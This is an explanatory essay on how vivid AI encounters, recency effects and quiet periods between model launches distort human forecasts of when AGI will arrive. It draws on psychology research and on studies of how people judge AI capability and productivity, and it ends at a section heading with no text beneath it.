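# How striking encounters with AI systems, and the quiet between launches, sway forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

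## Why a memorable encounter can count for too much

An AI timeline is a person's or group's forecast of when a stated level of AI will exist. Forecasters usually give it as a median date, by which they think arrival is as likely as not, or as a probability that this level will exist by some year. The level is most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people, though definitions differ between surveys and forecasting sites. The people who make these forecasts also use chatbots, watch demonstrations and read the coverage of new models, and these experiences are evidence about how fast AI is improving. Long before anyone asked about AI forecasts, psychologists had learned a good deal about how much weight experiences like these deserve and whether people give them too much.

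Suppose a software engineer on a forecasting site puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 30% on Monday. On Tuesday she tries a newly released coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little supervision. In twenty minutes it finds a fault in her program that she had failed to find in two days. On Wednesday she raises her estimate to 50%. She learned something on Tuesday, but it is much less clear whether it justified an increase of 20 percentage points.

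Three things could have inflated the move, and they are easy to confuse. The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The recency effect is the tendency to give the latest observations more influence than their information warrants. Vividness is whatever makes an experience memorable, such as being first-hand, concrete or surprising, regardless of its value as evidence. The three often occur together, but they can also occur separately. The engineer may remember a game that a computer won ten years ago better than anything since, in which case the availability heuristic gives more weight to an old event. She could also show the recency effect without relying on memory, if she keeps every test result of the past five years in a spreadsheet but draws her trend line through only the last two rows.

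### What comes easily to mind

The standard account of availability is Tversky and Kahneman's *Availability* (1973). It starts from the observation that people generally recall common things faster than rare ones, so ease of recall is a fair guide to frequency. It is a poor guide when something other than frequency makes an example easy to recall. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K as the third letter. Of the 152 people, 105 chose the first position for most of the letters, and the median estimate was that the letters appeared there twice as often as in third place. Paying people for accuracy in a variant of the task did not change the results.

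Another of their experiments is closer to the engineer's situation. Participants heard a recording of 39 names, one every two seconds. Nineteen belonged to very famous people of one sex and twenty to less famous people of the other. Some participants wrote down the names they remembered, on average 12.3 of the 19 very famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones. Others judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of these 99 people wrongly picked the sex with the very famous names. They had all just heard the whole list, so the error didn't come from missing information. A year of AI results is much like that list, with a few famous results and many more that few people could name a month later.

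Unlike the letters and the names, AGI has no past arrivals to count. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people judge how likely a unique event is either by searching memory for similar cases or by constructing a story that leads from the present to the event, and that the easier the story is to construct, the more probable the event seems. In their best-known illustration, a driver who passes an overturned car feels for a while that an accident is more likely. Similarly, they suggested that a film about an accidental nuclear war leaves a viewer more worried about one. They supported both examples by appealing to the reader's own experience and measured nothing, so the step from counting names to forecasting unique events rests on analogy. The analogy is plausible, since the engineer had to imagine on Monday how software might come to do her job and could rely on memory by Wednesday.

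Tversky and Kahneman's work doesn't settle whether practice protects regular forecasters from such errors. They remarked that they knew of no reason to think stockbrokers, political analysts or research psychologists less prone to them, but this was an opinion, not a finding. Their participants also never received scores on question after question over years, as users of a forecasting site can.

Availability can also make people too calm. The geographer Robert Kates, whom Tversky and Kahneman quote, observed in 1962 that managers on flood plains seemed to treat the floods they had recently lived through as the upper limit of what they needed to prepare for. The essay *Availability*, on Read the Sequences, recounts a 1978 study by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues in which people thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. They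 also thought homicide was more common than suicide, although suicide was twice as common. People overestimated the much-discussed causes of death and underestimated the others. A forecaster who has heard nothing about AI for a few months may likewise underestimate the chance that advanced AI will arrive soon, whatever the laboratories have done in the meantime.

Growth is hard to judge from a first impression. Tversky and Kahneman gave people five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8, which is 40,320. The median estimate was 512 when the sequence began 1 × 2 × 3, and 2,250 when it began 8 × 7 × 6. People worked out a few steps and extrapolated, so the order changed the estimate more than fourfold, and both groups fell far short because the product grows faster at every step. If AI capability really is accelerating, an engineer who extrapolates from one evening with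 an AI system could therefore predict too little progress as well as too much.

### The feeling of ease

The experiment with the names doesn't show how participants made their judgments. They found the famous names easier to recall, and they also recalled more of them. They might have judged by how easy recall felt, or by the names they recalled, which were a lopsided sample. If only the second happens, the heuristic is close to a truism, since everybody judges from what comes to mind.

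Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, separated the number of examples people recall from the ease of recalling them by asking for either six or twelve examples of their own behaviour. Most people can produce eight or nine and struggle after ten, so those who must give twelve end up with more examples but a stronger sense that examples are scarce. In the first experiment, 40 women at a German university described occasions on which they had been assertive or unassertive, then rated their own assertiveness on a ten-point scale. Those who described six assertive occasions rated themselves at 6.3 on average, and those who described twelve at 5.2. The order reversed for unassertive occasions, with averages of 5.2 after six and 6.2 after twelve. In both cases, the women who gave more examples of a trait were less convinced that they had it.

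With so few participants, the result only approached statistical significance (p < .071). A repetition with 158 students found the same crossing pattern, this time statistically significant (p < .02), though the differences were smaller, at about half a point on a nine-point scale. Schwarz and colleagues also checked whether people had padded the list of twelve with weak examples, which would have explained the result without involving feelings. Independent judges rated the last two examples from a sample of participants and found those from the longer lists no weaker.

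The third experiment, with 78 women, tested the role of this feeling directly. Participants listened to meditation music while they wrote, and the experimenters told them that the music made certain memories easier to retrieve. Some could therefore attribute the ease or difficulty of recall to the music. Among those who could not, the earlier pattern returned, with scores of 5.6 after six assertive examples and 4.5 after twelve. The pattern reversed among those who could, with scores of 3.9 after six and 4.8 after twelve. Once people had another explanation for the ease, they stopped treating it as information about themselves. The overall reversal was clear (p < .001), but the evidence for the individual comparisons within it was weak.

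Rating your own assertiveness is different from forecasting, but *The availability heuristic revisited* also describes a follow-up that used the same kind of misdirection for estimates of frequency. The 28 undergraduates gave the lowest estimates when they believed that something irrelevant had helped their recall, and the highest when they believed that it had hindered them. The sample was small, but Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) pooled the experiments of this type and found a medium-sized effect. The feeling of ease accounted for only part of that effect, which shrank by up to a third once they allowed for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

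For the engineer, the difficulty of recalling examples matters most in a quiet period, when months pass without a widely noticed AI launch, whether or not progress continues. If only the content of memory counted, a quiet period would not change her estimate of the pace of progress, because she would have the same examples as before. If difficulty counts too, failing to name a recent advance may lower her estimate, even though what she can recall depends on what reached the news. The number of examples she tries to list should also matter. She will easily name three impressive things AI did this year, but struggling to name twelve may make the year seem slow.

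### Whether vividness persuades

The argument so far has assumed that a vivid experience carries extra weight, but support for this is more uneven than for any of the other psychological claims involved. Psychologists mostly take their definition of vividness from Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, who in 1980 described vivid information as emotionally interesting, concrete and close to the person in time, place or the senses. An evening spent using a coding agent on one's own program closely fits that description.

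Researchers have disagreed sharply about how much vivid information affects judgment. *Beyond the obvious*, a study of how people process such information, takes it as established that it "carries a disproportionate weight in judgment", and cites experiments from 1977 to 1986. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson, who reviewed the laboratory work in 1982, had concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all". Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, likewise noted that vividness often had no effect on attitudes, and that when it did, it could shift them in either direction.

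*Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016), the fullest review of the evidence, pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. Some people received a vivid version of a message (a photograph, a personal story, concrete wording) and others a plain version. On average, the vivid versions moved attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions to act by 0.39. Without the most extreme results, the figures fell to 0.17 and 0.22. A difference of 0.17 is slight. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who saw the vivid message would have the more favourable attitude about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

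Even that may overstate the effect. Blondé and Girandola had to leave out experiments that reported a null result without the underlying averages, and the small studies they included tend to show large effects, a common sign that failed studies went unpublished. They judged such bias unlikely, which is generous given that their formal test for it fell only just short of significance. The experiments' results also varied far more than chance would explain. In one of them, by Frey and Eagly, a vivid editorial persuaded people less than a dull one, apparently because the colourful details distracted them from the argument. Rebecca Collins and colleagues found in 1988 that people rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but that these messages changed their attitudes no more than less vivid ones did. People may therefore overestimate how much vividness persuades.

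Some of the variation bears on forecasting. Vividness had larger effects where people remembered more of the message, though this finding rests on eight experiments for attitudes and four for intentions. One experiment that Blondé and Girandola describe found no effect of vividness at first but found one after a delay, which suggests that people remember vivid details longer than dull ones. Forecasters seldom write down a number within an hour of an encounter with an AI system. By the time they do, they may remember the encounter clearly but have forgotten the table of test results that came with the launch. Personal testimony also had a stronger effect on intentions than other kinds of vividness. However, all of these experiments measured attitudes towards products, health advice and the like, not estimates of probabilities or dates.

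The case against the engineer's 20 points can rest on a tendency that is better supported than the effect of vividness. People attend to how strongly the evidence points in one direction and neglect how much of it there is. Tversky and Kahneman also described this tendency, and *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) illustrates it with two rules for predicting whether a film will be good. One rule is right 90% of the time and the other 80%, but the first has a tenth as many cases behind it, and people tend to prefer it by more than they should. A coding agent that succeeds on the only problem the engineer gave it has a perfect record over one case. She could give that record too much weight even if the success were dull, as long as it was complete.

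### How lumpy launches mislead someone who remembers everything

The recency effect can shift a forecast even when the forecaster forgets nothing. Suppose a measure of AI capability rises 5 points every four months, with the whole gain on launch day. The true average rate is 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 points a month. A forecaster with the complete record estimates the rate as a weighted average of past monthly gains. She gives the latest month a weight of 1/2, the month before 1/4, the one before that 1/8, and so on, so that the weights add up to 1.

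Just after a launch, the months with a gain are the latest, the fifth latest, the ninth latest and so on. Their weights are 1/2, 1/32, 1/512 and so on, which add up to 8/15. The other months contribute nothing, so her estimate is 5 × 8/15 = 2.67 points a month, more than twice the true rate. Each quiet month then moves every past launch one place further back, which halves its weight and so halves her estimate. Three months after the launch, the estimate is 0.33.

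If what she calls AGI is 20 points away, she calculates the time left by dividing 20 by her estimated rate. At the true rate of 1.25 points a month, closing that gap would take 20 ÷ 1.25 = 16 months, or four more launches.

| Months since the last launch | Her estimate (points a month) | Her forecast (months to go) | Actual months to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.67 | 7.5 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 15 | 15 |
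| 2 | 0.67 | 30 | 14 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 60 | 13 |

Her forecast swings between 7.5 and 60 months, although the arrival date stays the same. She is right once in each cycle, by coincidence. Real forecasts have shown broadly similar swings, including one on the public forecasting site Metaculus between 2020 and 2022.

Her four estimates of the rate average exactly 1.25, so over a full cycle she is not biased about the pace of progress. But her forecasts of the remaining time average 28 months, because dividing by a very small rate gives a very long wait. In this example, the quiet months distort her forecasts more than the excitement does. On launch day she forecasts less than half the true wait, and three months later she forecasts more than four times the true wait.

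Her forecasts vary less if she gives older months more weight. If each month counts 90% as much as the next, instead of half as much, the forecasts range only from about 14 to 19 months. If she gives equal weight to the last four months, or to any whole number of launch cycles, she gets 1.25 every time. But someone who averages over two years will be slow to notice a real change in the trend, such as progress doubling in the spring. Some extra weight on recent data is therefore sensible whenever the pace may be shifting, but with launches this far apart, halving the weight for each earlier month favors recent data far too much.

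### What a quiet quarter should do to a forecast

In that example, the launches follow a schedule that anyone could work out from the record. Neither a launch on the expected day nor a quiet month between launches provides new information, so neither should change the forecast arrival date. Real launches are less regular and their size is uncertain, so their absence is informative, and it is correct for forecasts to drift somewhat later during a quiet period.

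Go back to the engineer on Monday, at 30% for AGI by 2030. Suppose she thinks there is a 25% chance of a striking launch this quarter, and that one would justify a rise to 39%. With no launch, which has a chance of 75%, she will end the quarter at some other figure, x. Her two possible futures have to average out to her present view:

0.25 × 39 + 0.75 × x = 30

The first term is 9.75, which leaves 20.25 for the second, so x = 20.25 ÷ 0.75 = 27. If there is no launch, her probability must fall to 27%. This rule is called conservation of expected evidence. It requires a person's current probability to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. If the two differ, she can already predict which way her probability will move on average, and she has no reason to wait before changing it. A launch would raise her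 probability by 9 points, while no launch would lower it by only 3, because no launch is three times as likely.

A forecaster breaks the rule if she rises to 39% at every launch but stays at 30% in between because she thinks that is steadfast. On Monday, her expected figure for the end of the quarter is 0.25 × 39 + 0.75 × 30 = 32.25%, above her current 30%. She is planning to become more confident without having learned anything, and over several quarters her forecast will rise and never fall.

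Each additional quiet quarter lowers the forecast further. Suppose the engineer's reasoning applies equally to each quarter, and that launches in different quarters are independent given whether AGI will come by 2030. Four quarters without a striking launch then lower her probability of AGI by 2030 from 30% to about 19%. Someone who looked only at her published numbers might conclude that she had become discouraged, although she had only applied Monday's assumptions four times.

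The same reasoning applies to a launch that everyone expects. The engineer learns almost nothing from its arrival on schedule, but she can learn from how far the new model beats or misses her expectations. A disappointing model should move her forecast towards later dates, just as a quiet quarter would.

Wednesday's 50% could still be right. If a striking launch justifies 50%, the equation gives 23.3% for a quiet quarter, and that pair satisfies the rule as well as 39% and 27% do. Conservation of expected evidence relates the rises to the falls but doesn't determine their size. The size depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. A rise from 30% to 39% is right if a striking launch this quarter is about 1.5 times as probable in a world where AGI arrives by 2030 as in one where it does not. A rise to 50% needs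 a ratio of about 2.3. Any attentive forecaster's estimate would rise after a striking launch and fall without one, so to show that hers was biased, a critic has to argue that seeing a coding agent repair one stubborn program has a likelihood ratio below 2.3.

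## Experiments on what people conclude from using AI

The engineer watched a coding agent repair one program. How far this should move her forecast depends on what the repair implies about work she has not seen it do. Nobody can try an AI system on every task, so people judge it from a handful of answers and infer the rest. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments on how people make these inferences and how their views change after they use AI for realistic work.

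### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

A student who solves a problem that most of her class gets wrong can probably solve the easier ones too. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested whether people make the same inference about ChatGPT. They use the term "human projection" for the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for an AI system.

For students, it is sound to infer more about ability from correct answers to hard problems and from mistakes on easy ones. Suppose a strong student solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80% and 10%. The strong student is then six times as likely to solve a hard problem, but only about 1.2 times as likely to solve an easy one. The weak student makes four times as many mistakes as the strong one on easy problems (20% against 5%), but only 2.25 times as many on hard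 ones (90% against 40%).

If one AI model is right 82% of the time and another 60%, regardless of how hard people find the problem, a correct answer is 82 ÷ 60 = 1.4 times as probable from the better model. This ratio is the same for problems from primary school and from the last year of high school. Someone who applied the students' ratio of six to a model's success on a hard problem would therefore overreact.

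ChatGPT's results on school mathematics in 2023 fitted this flat pattern. Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international test of schoolchildren, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly, and the adults 67%. It missed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, a pattern that none of the human test-takers showed.

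In a December 2023 experiment, 911 people each worked through ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one, with a small payment for accuracy. Another 222 people did the same for a randomly chosen person. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, the estimated chance of success fell by 3.2 percentage points for ChatGPT and by 6.5 points for the person. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. They overrated it on problems that people find easy and underrated it on those that people find hard.

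Dreyfuss and Raux then examined how people change their minds, which is closer to the engineer's situation. About 800 participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a particular hard problem. They then saw its answer to a different problem, from either the easiest or the hardest tenth, learned whether the answer was correct, and estimated the chance again. By Dreyfuss and Raux's figures, a success raised estimates about 13 percentage points more on a problem that 87% of people fail than on one that 7% fail, and a failure lowered them about 5 points more on the easier problem. ChatGPT's accuracy did not vary with how hard the problems were for people, so its performance did not justify either difference.

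A fault that the engineer failed to find in two days may have been hard only for a human reader, so its repair may be weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who has read the same file fifty times can overlook a misspelled name that a program would find at once by comparing every name with every other.

Dreyfuss and Raux do not call human projection a bias. People who know little about how a model works have few better guides to its performance than how hard humans find a task, and without that guide they would have to learn the model's strengths slowly, task by task. How badly projection misleads them depends on how closely the model's performance tracks human difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux measured this for one model from 2023 on school mathematics, but they cite later work that finds similar mismatches in newer systems.

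To test whether longer use would correct the error, Dreyfuss and Raux gave 117 people a series of 60 problems. Participants could delegate each problem to an AI system or to a person, and after each choice they learned whether the answer was right. Half the problems were at grade-school level and half at high-school level. The AI system solved 66% of both sets, while people solved 78% of the easier set and 23% of the harder one. The best policy was to use people for the easier set and AI for the harder one.

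After 60 rounds, many participants still chose AI for both sets. Of those introduced to the system as "Morgan", with a human-like logo, 34% did so, compared with 15% of those introduced to it as a "black box". In the "Morgan" group, 55% chose the best policy, against 73% in the "black box" group. In an earlier run with 309 people, the "black box" group also over-used AI less but did not choose the best policy more often, perhaps because participants had misjudged which problems people find hard. Long use evidently does not remove the error by itself, and a chatbot's human manner seems to make it worse.

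Human projection can also make people too pessimistic. Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData.org, answers parents' questions by choosing from answers that people have checked in advance. It sometimes misunderstands a question and returns a sound answer to a different one. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and prospective parents five real exchanges with Dewey. The first three answers were useful and the last two were useless. Half the participants saw useless answers that a person might plausibly have given, and the other half saw stranger ones. Asked which brand of car seat to buy, for example, Dewey might explain where to install the seat, or recommend a brand of baby food.

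Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless, but participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further after the strange answers, and their trust fell 75% further. At the end, 39% of those who had seen the strange answers asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Within three weeks, only about 6 people who had seen the strange answers (1.3%) and about 15 of the others (3.3%) had used it.

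The same person can overreact in both directions. Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT passed an MBA course exam and miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". Someone who assumes that AI finds the same tasks easy or hard as people do will conclude from the exam that it is generally brilliant and from the miscount that it is generally incompetent. Her view of AI will depend on which she heard about last.

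Other work suggests that people struggle to imagine an AI system with uneven abilities. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports an experiment in which people overestimated AI systems relative to themselves and expected the systems' different abilities to rise and fall together. They still expected this after seeing evidence against it. The assumption matters for forecasts of AGI, which requires competence at most cognitive work, because someone who holds it would take one spectacular success as a sign that the other abilities are close behind.

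### How a better model can do worse in use

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how far people carry a conclusion from one task to another. They define a human generalization function, b(x | x′, f), as the probability a person gives to an AI model f answering question x correctly after she has seen its answer to another question, x′. For the engineer, x′ is the fault in her program, and x could be any other task an AGI would have to do.

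To measure this function, Vafa and colleagues asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to another question, and let them revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 kinds of test task, including law, mathematics, moral philosophy and logic puzzles. In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most people did not change their estimate, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs likely to change people's minds.

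These results suggest that an impressive answer doesn't always make people expect success everywhere. BERT predicted that a correct answer to a question about a television sitcom would hardly affect anyone's confidence in an AI system's arithmetic. A mistake had a predicted 46% chance of changing someone's estimate, compared with 32% for a correct answer. A forecaster who shortens her AGI timeline after seeing an AI system repair one program is generalising much further than most of these respondents did between two exam questions. She may have good reasons, since programming is useful for building AI, but she needs an argument that connects the repair to the rest of the work.

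When people generalise wrongly about what a model can do, a more capable model can get a larger share of their questions wrong. Vafa and colleagues describe two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker model can do nothing else, and its user learns to give it only arithmetic. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Its user sees it succeed at the advanced subject and trusts it with all mathematics. If she gives it 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, it answers 200 of the 300 correctly, while the weaker model, given 100 arithmetic questions, answers them all correctly.

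The stronger model still produced twice as many correct answers, so whether it did worse depends on how much harm the 100 wrong ones do. Vafa and colleagues accounted for this harm when they compared eight models. They scored each model by how well people's expectations matched its actual answers, and penalized misplaced trust more heavily as mistakes became more harmful. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569 out of 1, for a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it is more likely to be right than wrong. GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, for a user who demands 99% confidence, while Alpaca, a far smaller model, scored highest, at 0.392.

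The reversal rests on differences of about 0.01, from 500 sampled pairs of questions. This part of the work also used BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs, so no one actually chose when to use a model. The calculus example shows that overconfidence can make a better model worse in use, but the comparison of real models gives only weak evidence of how often this happens.

These experiments mostly test what people infer from a single answer, whereas regular users see a run of successes and failures. A recency effect would lead them to give too much weight to the end of the run. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people sequences of eight predictions, each marked as a success or a failure, and asked whether they would count on the next one to succeed. The researchers attributed the same sequences to an AI model, a human forecaster or dice.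 Some pairs of sequences were mirror images, each with six successes, but one began with four successes in a row and the other ended with them.

The total number of successes influenced people most when they thought the sequence came from a human forecaster, less when they thought it came from an AI model, and least when they thought it came from dice. People strongly expected a reversal after a streak from the dice, but they responded to the AI model's streaks much as they did to the human forecaster's. Herold and colleagues conclude that people treat AI as partly human. Their comparison gives no reason to think that a recent streak by an AI model sways people more than the same streak by a person. Any recency effect in AI forecasts may therefore be no stronger than usual.

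### First impressions and how long they last

In the experiments described so far, participants only read a system's answers. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang studied people who used ChatGPT for their own kind of work, many for the first time. In January and February 2023, they recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each completed two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email, and could earn bonuses for quality.

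Between the two tasks, half of the professionals, chosen at random, signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and were allowed to use it. The others signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had the same inconvenience. Of those with access to ChatGPT, 68% had never used it before, and 80% used it on the second task. Access cut the average time spent on that task by 40%, and evaluators who did not know which group had written what rated the quality 18% higher. The professionals with access therefore had a striking encounter with AI and good reason to be impressed.

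Their attitudes shifted immediately. They enjoyed the work more than the other group did, by 0.5 standard deviations, and were more optimistic overall about AI's future effects on their occupation, by a modest 0.2. They were also more concerned (p < 0.01) and more excited (p < 0.001) about those effects. When Noy and Zhang surveyed the participants again after two weeks, the differences had disappeared, and they were still absent after two months.

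This is the clearest experimental sign that a first encounter can produce a temporary change of mood. People who answered a question about AI's future that afternoon gave different answers from those they would have given two weeks later. But Noy and Zhang compared two groups, so the gap between them could have closed because the people who used ChatGPT in the experiment had overreacted and then corrected themselves, or because the comparison group caught up. After two weeks, 18% of the comparison group had used ChatGPT at work in the past week, and after two months 27% had. Among those who had used it in the experiment, the figures were 34% and 42%.

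The same figures show that a difference of about 15 percentage points in actual use of ChatGPT persisted for two months after the difference in mood had gone. Participants seem to have retained what they learned about its usefulness for their work, even though their feelings about the future had faded. Likewise, a forecaster whose excitement about a launch fades within a month may still retain what they learned from it.

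In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) expected hands-on use to worry people. In July 2023, they recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the UK who already had ChatGPT accounts. They encouraged about half of them to use it for three tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging the persuasiveness of two opposing texts, and answering questions about a difficult passage. They told the others to do the same tasks without it.

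Before collecting the data, Haslberger and colleagues registered the hypothesis that ChatGPT users would be more afraid of losing their jobs to technology and more negative about AI. But using ChatGPT did not increase the risk participants saw to their own jobs, and it made them more positive about AI. They were more likely to think that AI would benefit them and society, and less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it.

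Participants did not feel less secure in their jobs after using ChatGPT for three tasks. This is indirect evidence against a large shift toward believing that AI would soon match human workers. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that participants may have seen themselves as early adopters who stood to gain from the technology. Such people could expect rapid progress and still feel secure. All of them had accounts before the study began, so many had probably already been surprised by what ChatGPT could do.

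Some experiences with AI leave people's attitudes unchanged, even when the experiences clearly matter to them. In February 2023, another group of researchers hired American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They assigned each worker a task that paid either $3 or $1, and told some that an algorithm had made the decision and others that a member of staff had. The assignment was actually random, and everyone did the same work. The 1,502 workers who completed the final survey answered questions before the task and again several days afterwards.

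Participants whose "boss" was the algorithm were less satisfied and put less effort into the work. But their support for using algorithms in public decisions, such as granting parole or placing police patrols, did not change. The estimated effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.010 on a standardised scale, and none was statistically significant. Whether the algorithm had given them the better or the worse job made no difference either.

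The task the workers did had more influence. They rated eight comments by experts, which were mostly favourable predictions about AI for some workers and comments about fashion for others. The AI comments raised support for algorithms by about 0.04 points on the same scale, and the difference remained in a follow-up 4 to 7 days later. A few short texts thus raised support when a personal experience with money at stake had not. This is consistent with how weak the evidence is that vividness persuades, but it bears only loosely on the engineer's case, because the algorithm had shown the workers no particular skill and supporting its use in government is different from believing in its abilities.

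### Felt speed and measured speed

Unlike attitudes, beliefs about working speed can be checked against a correct value. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, compared how much AI seemed to speed up programmers with its actual effect. Their trial at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran from February to June 2025. It included 16 experienced developers who maintained large open-source projects and had worked on them for an average of five years.

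Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. The developers reported their own working times and mostly recorded their screens. At the end, they estimated how much AI had changed their speed overall.

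| | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it. They later thought they had needed 80, but the measured figure was 119. The measurement was imprecise because there were so few developers, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time. Even the lower end was far from the 20% less time the developers thought they had taken.

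Becker and colleagues found that months of first-hand use did little to correct developers' mistaken expectations of AI. The developers were too optimistic before they began, and their estimate of the time AI saved them moved only slightly towards the truth, from 24% to 20%. Outside experts, who had only a description of the trial, were further off. The trial therefore doesn't show that using AI inflates people's opinion of it, as is sometimes claimed. But its actual result is almost as serious for a forecaster, because if someone can work with a tool for dozens of hours and still not know whether it makes her faster or slower, her impression of the speedup is weak evidence about AI progress.

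One reason may be that users like the engineer know how long a task took with AI, but not how long it would have taken without it. She may also remember the coding agent's quick repair better than the time she spent writing instructions and checking results, as the availability heuristic would predict. Becker and colleagues did not test this explanation. They considered 21 features of the work and the trial that might have caused the slowdown, and found evidence for five. They cautioned that their result applies to experienced people on large projects with high standards, and that AI could still help in many other settings.

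The original result is also out of date, as METR (2026) acknowledged in a February follow-up. The new experiment began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no change, but the estimate for the returning developers was now a speedup rather than the slowdown estimated in the original experiment.

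METR regards these figures as very weak evidence, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. The experiment therefore left out many of the tasks on which AI was likely to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task had taken.

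For these reasons, METR thinks the estimates probably understate the real gain, and that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. This is a reasonable reading, but it relies partly on developers' own sense of which tasks benefit from AI, and the first trial had shown that sense to be unreliable. The follow-up doesn't show whether their impressions have become more accurate, but it does rule out using the 2025 slowdown to conclude that anyone who felt faster in 2026 was really slower.

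The impressions have grown. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said that AI had made them three times as fast. Respondents put the gain in the value of their work lower, at between 1.4 and 2 times. Working three times as fast would cut the time a task takes by 67%. None of the intervals in the February follow-up includes a reduction that large, although those experiments missed the tasks with the largest gains and the survey asked about later tools.

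METR gave several tentative reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Its own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey, and METR suspects they had the earlier gap between felt and measured speed in mind. If so, knowing about the error makes people more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate, since they could overcorrect.

### From impressions to timelines

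None of these experiments asked people when they expected AGI both before and after an encounter with AI. METR's survey came closest to a forecast. Respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to do so by 2.5 by March 2027. But this forecast was about their own work, and METR did not randomly give some respondents a new tool to see whether their answers changed.

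The outcomes measured in these experiments may not show how people's timelines change. A person may become more enthusiastic about AI without thinking that it will improve sooner. She may also raise her opinion of a model's present ability but keep the same timeline, because she had expected a model that good by now. Her forecast could also change a lot while her attitude towards algorithms in government stays the same. Of all the results, human projection is probably the most relevant to timelines, because it concerns beliefs about what a system can do, and any AGI forecast depends on such beliefs.

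The participants also differed from the people who make AI forecasts. Most were online survey workers, professionals or ordinary users, and few had practice putting probabilities on future events. Expertise alone did not prevent large errors. In the developer trial, economists and machine-learning researchers made the worst predictions, though they were predicting the result of a single unusual experiment.

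Most of the models tested date from 2023 to early 2025, and it is hard to say which way this biases the results. Newer systems can make a stronger first impression, which might change people's views more. They may also make fewer of the elementary mistakes that led users to lose trust in Dewey. And if a newer model fails mostly on tasks that people also find hard, then human difficulty is a better guide to its abilities than it was to ChatGPT's in 2023.

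Researchers could directly test how using AI affects forecasts by asking several hundred forecasters for their AGI timelines, then randomly assigning half to use a new coding agent for a week and the other half to read its test results. They would ask everyone for a new timeline at the end of the week and again a month later. If the users shortened their timelines more than the readers did, but lengthened them again over the next month while the readers' timelines stayed the same, using the agent had probably influenced their forecasts too much. If the users' larger change lasted, they might have learned something about the agent that wasn't in its test results.

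## A Metaculus question from GPT-3 to Gato, 2020 to 2022

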